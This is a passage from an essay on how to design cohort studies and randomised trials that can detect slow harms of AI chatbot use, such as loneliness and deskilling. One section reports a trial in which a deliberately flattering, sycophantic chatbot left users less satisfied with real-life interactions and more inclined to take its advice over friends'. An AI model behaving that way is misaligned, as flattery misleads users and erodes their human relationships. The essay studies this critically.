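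Other explanations are harder to rule out, because the study had no centres that went without AI throughout. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Three months is also a very short time for a doctor who has done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. The researchers suggest that using AI may make doctors less motivated and focused when it is off. If so, the problem is attention, and it might go away after a few weeks without AI, which the study didn't test.

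However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results a reassuring signal that doctors learn from the AI over time. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the loss. A good study would randomise when each centre gets the AI, measure unaided detection for a year or more, and then switch the AI off for long enough to see whether detection recovers. Until then, the Polish result is a serious warning about one skill and one kind of image-recognition system, but much weaker evidence about chatbots.

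### Counting benefits as well

AI also helps doctors while they are using it. In a Taiwanese study of people who had tested positive for blood in their stool, AI-assisted colonoscopy found adenomas in about eight more patients per hundred, according to CNA's *糞便潛血陽性 研究：AI輔助大腸鏡增小腺瘤偵測率* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds 8 points to detection when it is on and takes away 6 when it is off. A clinic that uses it for 90% of patients gains 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 points overall, while one that uses it for 20% loses 3.2. If researchers measured only unaided skill, they would find the same 6-point loss in both clinics, and the first might stop using AI even though it was helping its patients.

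The choice of baseline matters just as much. After the Polish centres introduced AI, detection was about 3 points higher on days with AI than on days without it. But even with AI, detection was about 3 points lower than in the months before its introduction. If a trial measured people only after everyone had got used to AI, researchers could mistake a recovery of lost performance for a benefit.

Benefits and harms can also occur together in the same person. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research with this pattern. A study that measured only mood or only friendships would miss either the harm or the benefit. In education, *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 helped students solve maths problems but left them worse at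 solving later ones alone. It also cites research in which students who practised on AI-generated questions got higher exam scores. The effect seems to depend on whether the AI does the work or makes the student do it, and a study that measured only harms could easily miss this.

The study plan should pair each harm with a matching benefit, and researchers should measure both at every follow-up. For example, they could measure time with friends alongside relief from loneliness, or unaided performance alongside performance with AI. Comfort and faster work appear on the first day, while losing a friendship or forgetting a skill may take years, so even a four-week trial that measures both harms and benefits will probably make AI look better than it is.

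## Following people over years

Trials rarely last for years, so much of the evidence on slow harms will have to come from cohort studies. The main cohort studies of AI companionship so far have lasted about a year, which is too short for many of the harms people worry about but long enough to reveal problems a five-year study would face.

### Whether loneliness or AI use comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. Their average age was 40, and half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia.

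In each survey, participants said how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for advice on life decisions, regular conversation or company. They also rated how emotionally isolated they felt, answered a broader set of questions about social connection, and reported major events such as a move, a breakup or a new baby. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

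Repeated surveys help researchers check for reverse causation by showing which change comes first. Folk and Dunn found that the answer depended on how they measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more social chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader and more stable) | Yes, less connected people went on to use chatbots more | No significant effect |

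Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a few months of chatbot use can change how isolated people feel but would not be expected to reshape their whole self-image. That is plausible, and it would mean that the broader measure takes more than a year to change. But she offered it after seeing the result. Using two measures also gave the study two chances to find an effect, and only one measure showed one.

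Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. In *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. He advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", since something else in people's lives might be making them both lonelier and more drawn to chatbots. The major life events in the survey don't obviously explain the pattern, because people didn't use chatbots more after them, but the survey's list would not have included a friend drifting away or a bout of depression.

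The evidence on teenagers is thinner. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Nagata, Hur and colleagues conclude that distress leads to AI use more consistently than AI use leads to distress, although for adolescents this rests mainly on that one study. Their conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with Folk and Dunn's result, because dependence differs from social use, and someone can feel more isolated without becoming depressed.

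A three-wave survey, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more socially anxious, and that socially anxious students were later lonelier. But after adjustment for earlier scores, feeling supported also predicted slightly less loneliness. The paper presents these results as short-term predictions, not causal effects.

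*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, provides less evidence about the order of events than its length suggests. Use at the start had no direct association with wellbeing a year later. Wellbeing was associated with use at follow-up, but the team measured both in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led to the use. The team also measured time spent with other people only at follow-up, so the study can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots.

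Surveys taken only once can't show whether distress or chatbot use came first. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 21% of 39,761 Ontario students had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, and those students were more likely to have serious emotional problems. If distress leads people to chatbots, as Folk and Dunn and the Chinese study both found, correlations like these would appear even if chatbots did no harm.

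A better cohort study would measure use and outcomes at least three times and relate earlier use to later outcomes among people who started out equally lonely. It would also vary the time between surveys, because surveys every four months can miss an effect that appears and fades within three weeks. A one-year study misses any effect that takes three years to appear.

### People who quit before the study began

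The Character.AI study was open only to people who had used the app for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Half of the participants had used it for more than a year. Someone who tried it, felt worse and left after two weeks could not take part. Excluding people like this causes prevalent-user bias, which can hide a harm completely.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion app, and 200 of them become lonelier by 0.5 standard deviations within three months. The average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 standard deviations. Half of the harmed users then quit, along with a tenth of the others, which leaves 100 harmed users and 720 unharmed ones. The average harm among these 820 people is (100 × 0.5) ÷ 820, or about 0.06. If researchers enrol them at this point and measure changes from then on, they will find none of this harm, because it is already included in their first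 scores.

The bias can also go the other way. In the Character.AI study, people who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using chatbots a year later. If casual users get bored and dependent users stay, a sample of existing users will make the app look worse than it is for a typical new user. Researchers who study only existing users can't tell which way their sample is biased.

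The remedy is a new-user design, in which researchers enrol people before their first use, or as close to it as possible, and count time from that first use. They compare the new users with similar people who have not started yet, and keep following users who quit. The Character.AI team did the last of these. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped, and the team kept them in the analysis with their current use set to zero. A measure of cumulative exposure would also have counted the months of use before they quit.

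Finding people who have never used AI is getting harder. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot, and more than a quarter used one daily. Non-users will also become less typical. By 2030, a teenager who has never used a chatbot may have very strict parents, no phone or a strong dislike of AI, and any of these could affect mental health. She will also have friends who use AI, so she won't be a clean comparison.

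Researchers can get around part of this problem by studying new kinds of use. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of schools in which 73.5% of pupils had used generative AI, but 78.8% had never used it for social reasons. Most of the pupils could therefore still become new users of AI companionship.

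The share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who use chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). At that pace, a cohort of 10,000 would gain about 600 such users a year. People who start in 2029 can then serve as the comparison group for those who start in 2027, instead of people who never start.

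### People who leave the study

In Folk and Dunn's study, 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys. In the Character.AI study, 37% of participants came back after a year. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in use, and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return.

Much of this loss occurred because the team had recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and about 60% of the original participants were no longer active there. A study that has to last five years needs its own contact details for each person, and preferably for a relative or friend as well. The Millennium Cohort Study, which has followed British children born in 2000–02, enrolled around 19,000 of them and still reached more than 9,700 at age 23, according to the UK Data Service (2026). That is about half of its participants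 after more than two decades, a larger share than the Character.AI study kept after one year.

Researchers can partly correct for dropout by giving extra weight to participants who resemble the ones who left. If a quarter of the lonely participants and half of the others stay, each remaining lonely participant counts four times and each of the other remaining participants counts twice. The weighted sample then has the same share of lonely people as the original. The Character.AI study used a related method that models which participants returned. Neither method can fully correct for unmeasured causes of dropout, such as a crisis that began after the last survey. A two-minute phone call to people who decline the full questionnaire would give at least a rough idea of how they are doing.

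### Confounders that earlier use has changed

In a study with several waves, the usual adjustment for confounders can give a wrong estimate. Suppose a student starts confiding in a chatbot in spring. By summer she is lonelier, partly because of the chatbot, so she uses it more in autumn. The following January she is depressed, and researchers want to know how much the whole year's use contributed.

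Her summer loneliness poses the same problem as closeness to parents did in the social media surveys. It confounds the effect of her autumn use, but it is also one of the ways her spring use harmed her, so ordinary regression can give a biased estimate whether or not the researchers adjust for it.

Marginal structural models avoid the choice by weighting participants. Suppose 100 participants are lonely in summer and 100 are not. Of the lonely participants, 80 use AI heavily in autumn, compared with 20 of the others. The researchers weight each person by one divided by the probability of using AI as much, or as little, as that person did.

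| Summer | Autumn use | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Heavy | 80 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| Lonely | Light | 20 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Not lonely | Heavy | 20 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Not lonely | Light | 80 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

After weighting, loneliness is equally common among heavy and light users, so it can no longer confound the comparison. The researchers do the same at every wave and multiply each person's weights together. They can then compare January depression between people with different histories of use without adjusting for summer loneliness, so the estimate still includes the harm that use caused by making people lonelier.

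The method works only if the researchers have measured every important common cause of AI use and depression, and if some lonely people are light users. If 99 of 100 lonely people used AI heavily, the method would count the one light user 100 times, and the result would depend on how that person happened to feel in January. This problem will become more common as AI use becomes nearly universal.

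Psychiatric researchers already use such methods for other exposures. *Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences* studied 3,171 participants in the Tokyo Teen Cohort whose loneliness was measured at ages 12 and 14. The main analysis used the g-formula, which addresses the same problem by predicting what would happen under each possible history. Marginal structural models gave much the same results. Adolescents who were lonely at both ages had about 2.4 times the risk of psychotic experiences at 16, but the study found no association for those who were lonely at 12 and no longer lonely at 14. A study that measured loneliness only at 12 would have mixed these two groups, and a study of AI that records only whether someone has ever been a heavy user would make a similar mistake.

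### Age, period and cohort

In Yap and colleagues' survey, 34.9% of Year 8 pupils (aged 12 to 13) used generative AI every day, compared with 24.1% of Year 10 pupils (aged 14 to 15). Pupils may use AI less as they get older, perhaps because those close to formal exams worry about sanctions. Or the younger group may be a more AI-minded generation that will still use it heavily at 15. Yap and colleagues raise both kinds of explanation, but a single survey can't distinguish between them.

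Following the same pupils for years helps less than one might hope, because three things could influence the results: age, period (the calendar year and everything going on in it) and birth cohort. Age is the current year minus the year of birth, so any two of these determine the third. Different combinations of influences can therefore produce exactly the same data. The table shows two explanations for the same made-up loneliness scores.

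| Born | Surveyed | Age | First explanation: 2 points in 2024, plus 1 for each later calendar year | Second explanation: 1 point for each year of age over 12, plus 1 for each birth year after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2024 | 14 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2010 | 2026 | 16 | 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 2012 | 2024 | 12 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 2012 | 2026 | 14 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

In the first explanation, something in the world, possibly AI, is making everybody lonelier. In the second, people get lonelier as they grow up and later generations are lonelier at every age, but the calendar year has no effect. Both explanations predict the same scores no matter how many people the researchers add or how long they continue the study.

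The same arithmetic makes it hard to study the effects of starting young. At 18, someone who began using AI at 12 has used it for six years, and someone who began at 16 has used it for two. If the first person is worse off, researchers can't tell whether the early start or the extra four years caused the harm. They could instead compare the two after two years of use each, but one would then be 14 and the other 18, so age could explain any difference.

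The effects of ageing, birth cohort and historical period are impossible to separate only when they are steady trends. If loneliness jumps in a single autumn among people of every age, neither ageing nor birth cohort is a good explanation. With most products, researchers could check whether the jump was larger among people who had switched to the new version. But when a company replaces its default model for everyone at once, there may be almost nobody still using the old version for comparison. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's free default in August 2025, shortly before many schools reopened. A rise in teenagers' loneliness that autumn could have come from the model, the new school year or something in the news.

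Researchers have a few partial remedies. Enrolling new 12-year-olds every few years lets them compare 14-year-olds in 2026, 2028 and 2030, which at least holds age constant. Data from before chatbots can show how much loneliness normally changes between ages 12 and 16. If researchers assume that this age-related change has stayed the same, they can estimate the other effects. They can also compare people of the same age who use different products on the same day, based on those products' trait scores. But people choose their products, which brings back confounding.

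### How many people a cohort needs

To compare two equal groups, researchers can use a simple formula:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Suppose heavy AI use makes people lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations a year, and the harm adds up. The constant 15.7 in the sample-size formula for comparing two equal groups gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold.

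| Years of follow-up | Total effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | about 39,250 |
| 2 | 0.04 | about 9,810 |
| 3 | 0.06 | about 4,360 |
| 5 | 0.10 | about 1,570 |

Detecting an effect five times as large takes one twenty-fifth as many people, so the longer study is cheaper even though it surveys each person more often. Two surveys of 78,500 people require 157,000 interviews, while six annual surveys of 3,140 people require fewer than 19,000.

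Longer follow-up also makes the result less sensitive to confounding. Suppose heavy users would have been 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than light users anyway. After one year the study would find a difference of 0.07, more than three times the true effect of 0.02. After five years it would find 0.15, one and a half times the true effect of 0.10. Adding participants wouldn't reduce this bias. Longer follow-up loses this advantage if the confounding also grows over time.

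The figure of 1,570 also assumes that nobody drops out and that light users stay light. If 72% of participants remain after five years, researchers have to start with about 2,180 people per group. If only 37% remain, they have to start with about 4,240. Now suppose half of the comparison group becomes heavy users halfway through. Those people accumulate 0.05 of harm, so the comparison group averages 0.025, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.075, and the required number rises from 1,570 to about 2,790.

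Longer follow-up reduces the number of participants needed only if the harm accumulates. If loneliness rises by 0.02 in the first year and then stays there, a five-year study still needs 39,250 people per group. At the recent pace of updates, participants on ChatGPT's free plan would also go through about 26 default versions in five years, so the study could measure the effect of having access to ChatGPT but not the effect of a particular version.

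### How a tobacco study kept up with vaping

The Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) study has followed Americans since 2013, while the e-cigarettes its participants use have changed repeatedly. It began with 45,971 adults and adolescents. *Concurrent Use of Tobacco and Cannabis and Internalizing and Externalizing Problems* reports that the researchers also enrolled 7,207 "shadow youths" aged 9 to 11, whom they would interview from the age of 12. This meant they could often question young people before they first used a tobacco product, as a new-user design requires.

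PATH also replaced people who left. The response rate among the original adolescents fell from 87.3% in the second wave to 72.3% in the fifth, according to *Is Adolescent E-Cigarette Use Associated With Subsequent Smoking?* In the fourth wave, PATH added 14,098 people, who made up 40% of that wave's youth sample. It recruited again in 2022–23, as *Tobacco and E-Product Use by US Adults With Disabilities* reports. New recruits keep the sample large and representative of the current population, but the later data on the people who left is still missing.

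The researchers asked about e-cigarettes in every wave but kept changing the wording. In the first wave, interviewers asked whether participants had ever used an e-cigarette and gave three brands as examples. From the second wave on, they asked about any "electronic nicotine product", including vape pens and hookah pens. *Age of e-cigarette initiation in USA young adults* assumes that both questions measured the same thing. That may be roughly right, but someone who had only ever used a hookah pen might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second, and would then look like a new user. A cohort study on AI could have the same problem if researchers changed "chatbot" to "AI assistant" in their questions. They could measure the effect by asking a random half of participants the old question and the other half the new one during the changeover.

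PATH asked about the features of people's devices as well as the brands. In the third wave, people said whether their device was rechargeable, took cartridges or could be refilled, and *An Examination of Device Types and Features* used the answers to sort devices into closed and open systems. Only 72 people's answers were missing or contradictory. Features last longer than brands, and users tend to know which ones they use. Most ChatGPT users could probably say whether they talked to it aloud or whether it remembered earlier conversations.

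Brand questions were still useful. In the fifth wave, PATH asked people which brand they usually or last used, which allowed *Consumption of JUUL vs. Other E-Cigarette Brands among U.S. E-Cigarette Users* to study JUUL separately. *Disposal practices of cigarettes and electronic nicotine products among adults* shows that by 2021 the questionnaire described pods and disposables, listed newer brands such as Puff Bar, and sorted devices into five types.

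Researchers can't add a question to a wave they have already finished. The first wave of PATH didn't include a question about friends' vaping, so *Mutual pathways between peer and own e-cigarette use among youth* had to leave that wave out. Studies of AI companionship should include questions about friends' AI use from the first wave.

A smaller vaping cohort shows how few participants can be left when researchers want to study switching. *Health Risks Associated with Adopting New-Generation Disposable Products Among Young Adults* started with 650 people who vaped, and researchers coded their devices every semester. 347 people had valid codes from at least two semesters, and only 89 participants switched from other devices to disposables during the two years.

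ChatGPT users often get a new model without doing anything, whereas vapers choose when to switch devices and can see the new one. Annual survey questions can therefore establish which ChatGPT features people used, but not which versions of the model.

### A cohort that can outlast the models

PATH's approach suggests a cohort with a part that stays fixed and parts that researchers expect to replace.

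| Part | What it contains | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | A loneliness scale, the PHQ-9, time spent with others, tests of unaided skills, life events, total AI use by purpose | As rarely as possible, and only after a wave that uses both wordings |
| Product module | Current products, features such as voice and memory, friends' AI use, permission to collect session logs | Every wave |
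| New participants | Children aged 9 to 11, plus a fresh sample of adults | Every two or three years |

The Character.AI study shows why the core has to include purpose. In the first survey, participants chose one main reason for using chatbots. Their answers suggested that many had several, so in the second survey they rated each reason separately. The new question was better, but the team could no longer directly compare companionship use between the two surveys.

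Annual surveys are too infrequent for some participants. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, recommends following high-risk adolescents, such as those who have been in hospital, often enough to catch short-term changes in suicidal thoughts and chatbot use. It also recommends recording whether they get treatment, because relying on a chatbot might delay it.

Starting a new cohort takes years, so adding AI questions to existing ones is usually better. A UK government research report similarly recommends investing in better measures within existing cohorts and household panels for work that takes longer than two or three years. These studies already have data on their participants from before chatbots, which researchers can't collect from a new cohort of teenagers.

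Few established youth cohorts have clearly done this. The best example is Born in Bradford: Age of Wonder, the source of Yap and colleagues' data. In 2024/25 it asked 1,443 pupils in three schools how often they used generative AI and for what, whether they trusted its answers, and whether they checked them. The results so far cover only one point in time, and most of the pupils are of Pakistani heritage and live in very deprived areas, so they don't represent British teenagers generally. But the cohort is continuing, and if the team repeats the questions, it can link AI use to later changes. RAND has also asked about chatbots in its American Youth Panel, where 1,009 people responded in November 2025.

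Other cohorts could do the same. The UK Data Service's list of new topics in the Millennium Cohort Study's latest survey includes personality, financial literacy and plans for parenthood, but not AI. An AI module in the next survey would add to two decades of data on the same people. In September 2026, researchers at King's College London began inviting children from an earlier study called REACT to take tests of memory, attention and thinking every six months, according to Imperial College London's *Effects of technology on cognition in youth*. They describe the subject as everyday digital technology. If they don't ask about AI separately, they will repeat a mistake from the social media dispute.

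Two new studies will start early enough to observe nearly every participant's first use of AI. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has announced Generation New Era, a £42.8 million study of 30,000 children born in 2026. It would be an excellent base for research on AI if the team includes the right questions. In the United States, the American Institutes for Research (AIR) plans to follow "AI-native" children and their families for a century, using surveys, interviews and school, work and health records. AIR's *The AI Century Study* describes a purely observational study that will not evaluate any particular AI product, which makes it suitable for the access question. But children born in 2026 won't be teenagers until 2039, so decisions about today's fourteen-year-olds will have to rely on existing cohorts.

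## Running short randomised trials again and again

Cohort studies can follow people for years, but they can't rule out that something other than AI made heavy users lonelier. Randomised trials can largely rule that out, but the ones on chatbots have lasted about a month at most. Researchers could accept that trials will be short and keep repeating them as new versions of the chatbots come out.

### What a few weeks can settle

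Random allocation deals with confounding, so a trial that keeps nearly all its participants can show, within the margin of chance, whether two treatments led to different average outcomes for those people over the weeks of the trial.

A short trial doesn't show what happens after it ends. Suppose a chatbot makes people 0.10 standard deviations lonelier after three weeks. If the effect kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 1.7 standard deviations after a year, which would be enormous. If it levelled off straight away, it would still be 0.10. A three-week trial can't distinguish between these outcomes, or detect a harm that first appears in the second year.

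The first weeks of use may also be unusual. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ways people's use of an AI tool changes over time. The excitement wears off, people learn what the tool is good for, they find uses its designers never intended, and some stop using it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the extra appeal of warm chatbots shrank by more than half over twenty sessions, so a one-day trial would have exaggerated it.

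### Giving people a chatbot

The more obvious design is to give people a chatbot and see what changes. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did this with 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, non-personal tasks or open-ended use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes registered in advance, which Phang and colleagues list as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

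Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier. Use was also modest, at a little over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that heavier use caused them, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use. Suppose 100 participants go through a breakup or lose a job after the first survey. They become one standard deviation lonelier and chat for 30 minutes a day, while everyone else chats for five. The heavy users will finish one standard deviation lonelier than the rest even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this difference, because the two groups were equally lonely then. To learn what heavier use does, researchers would have to randomise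 the amount of use, for example by asking some people to chat for ten minutes a day and others for an hour.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatting with the companion app Replika to a non-AI activity, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants did one or the other for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of the 183 people randomised, 155 finished, and the analysis covers only them. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured on a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

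This null result is weak evidence that Replika is harmless. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had only about a 24% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a correlation. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had a larger and more positive effect on their relationships. But nobody randomised how humanlike Replika seemed, and someone who enjoys the app may rate it highly on everything. Seeing Replika as humanlike was also not significantly related to scores on the social health scale, which measured people's social lives in more detail.

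A third trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), varied one trait of the chatbot. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, because uncritical support is most likely to do harm in those cases.

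People who used the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 rather than 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family as a source of advice. But the two groups spent about as much time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

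Participants didn't know which style of chatbot they had, so their expectations are less likely to explain the results than in most trials of this kind. The finding about satisfaction is still tentative, because the team had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. There is also little sign of harm building up. The shift towards taking advice from the chatbot appeared early and then persisted. Participants did feel increasingly understood over the three weeks, and faster with the flattering chatbot, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

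### Taking AI away from people who use it

A three-week-old habit may differ greatly from a three-year-old one, so Zhao and colleagues recruited people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites for 14 days in one group (306 people) and for one day in the other (319 people). The team included the one-day block so that both groups would experience giving up AI, which it hoped would make their expectations and dropout rates similar.

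The table shows how the 14-day group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra days without AI had no effect.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (p = 0.03) | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Emotional state | No significant effect | +0.08 (p = 0.29) |
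| Feeling competent | No significant effect | +0.18 (p = 0.004) |

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the 14-day group could use AI again. It may not have grown, though, since a 95% interval calculated from the second p-value runs from about −0.30 to −0.03. People became less lonely without feeling better in general, so a trial that measured only mood would have missed this effect.

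For research on slow-acting harm, the most interesting result is that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.02). We would expect this if the harm builds up over years, but people who signed up in 2022 may also differ from later users in age, work or personality, and any of these could change how they respond to a break. Daily time spent with AI made no difference to the effect (p = 0.97). That fits poorly with harm that accumulates by the hour, because heavy daily users should have accumulated more.

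The trial was not blind, because participants knew they had given up AI, and their expectations may have affected their answers at follow-up. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations, but logs from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use. The logs were noisy and covered only one product, so the mismatch is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the answers were biased.

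Dropout is another concern. In the 14-day group, 86% answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The follow-up results cover 442 people, or 71% of those who started (the methods section gives a slightly lower figure, 433). Suppose the people missing from the one-day group were 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, while the people missing from the 14-day group were, on average, as lonely as those who stayed. The true average of the one-day group would then be 0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations lower than it appeared, which would cancel the effect. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the final-survey results to account for dropout and got similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring but can't rule out this kind of bias.

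They had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. When a trial is too small to reliably detect the true effect, estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring p < 0.005 for new claims about the impact of AI and describing weaker results as "suggestive". By that standard, the main loneliness result and Ibrahim and colleagues' result on social satisfaction are both suggestive. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants.

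### What each design misses

Trials that give people a chatbot measure different effects from trials that take AI away. When researchers provide a chatbot, they observe the start of a habit at a dose they choose, often ten minutes a day. When they take AI away, they interrupt years of ordinary use, but they can measure only the part of its effect that reverses within weeks. The social media deactivation experiments had the same limitation.

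Trials that ask people to give up AI also attract different people from trials that provide it. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who can't face a week without a chatbot would probably refuse, so the sample may have left out the most dependent users. In trials that give people a chatbot, the comparison group is a bigger problem, because its members can open ChatGPT whenever they like. If a third of a no-AI group uses AI as much as the treated group does, a true effect of 0.15 will look like 0.10.

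Some people also broke the rules when AI was taken away. In the 14-day group, 81% of those who answered the final survey had kept to them. If the other 19% got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be 0.10 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.12.

The best evidence would come from running both kinds of trial with the same outcome measures. If loneliness rises when people start using a chatbot and falls when they stop, a fault in one design is unlikely to explain both results. If it rises when they start but doesn't fall when they stop, the harm may be real and slow to reverse.

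### A frozen model or the current product

Ibrahim and colleagues gave every group the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o and changed only how it responded to people's views, so any difference between the groups came from the response style and not from a model update. The disadvantage was that the model was already over a year old when the experiments began in January 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and the experiments ran until April.

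*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) used current products instead. For five weeks in the summer of 2024, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as usual. Agreement with a statement about feeling attached to the AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. Only 21 to 23 people used each product, which is far too few to compare the products with each other.

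The attachment figure is also hard to interpret. One of the suggested activities was trying to build a friendship with the AI, so the study partly measured whether people did as they were asked. Participants who were assigned a chatbot answered questions about it, while the others answered about AI in general.

A frozen model would be a good compromise if people came to treat it like the chatbots they use at home. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested this with 110 users of Replika and Character.AI. Participants first rated their own companions on 22 measures. They then talked once a week for four weeks to a plain "Study Bot" built on GPT-4.1 and rated it on the same measures.

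In the second week, most ratings of the Study Bot fell further below those of people's own companions. From about the third week, the gap began to close on 16 of the 22 measures. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a generic chatbot can reproduce much of the experience of a real companion. This probably overstates the similarity, because nine measures still differed significantly in week four, including the intensity of the relationship and how troubled people thought they would be if they lost the chatbot, which are among the most relevant to harm. Only 84 people took part in the fourth week, and if those who disliked the Study Bot had dropped out, its average ratings would have risen without anyone growing closer to it.

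Participants also carried their existing habits over to the new chatbot. Those who rated their own companion highly also rated the Study Bot highly, and many of the Study Bot's ratings were closest to those of people's own companions in the first week, before any relationship with it could have developed. To learn what a particular version does, researchers should record participants' earlier AI use and either recruit new users or run the trial long enough for old habits to fade.

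The research question should determine whether a trial uses a frozen or a current model. A trial that tests the effect of a particular version or trait needs a frozen model, preferably one whose weights are public, so that no company can withdraw it. A trial that tests the effect of access needs the current product.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed because updates during a study threaten its conclusions. This is good advice except in trials of access, where the updates are part of what the researchers want to study.

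Medical researchers who follow SPIRIT-AI plan before the trial how they will handle updates, and those who follow CONSORT-AI report which version of the algorithm they used. Both of these older sets of rules are based on the assumption that the treatment mostly stays the same. The newer framework has 33 guidelines that deal more directly with changing models and with people in control groups who use AI anyway. But it focuses on how well people perform tasks, and nobody has yet tested whether following it makes studies better.

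### Many small trials

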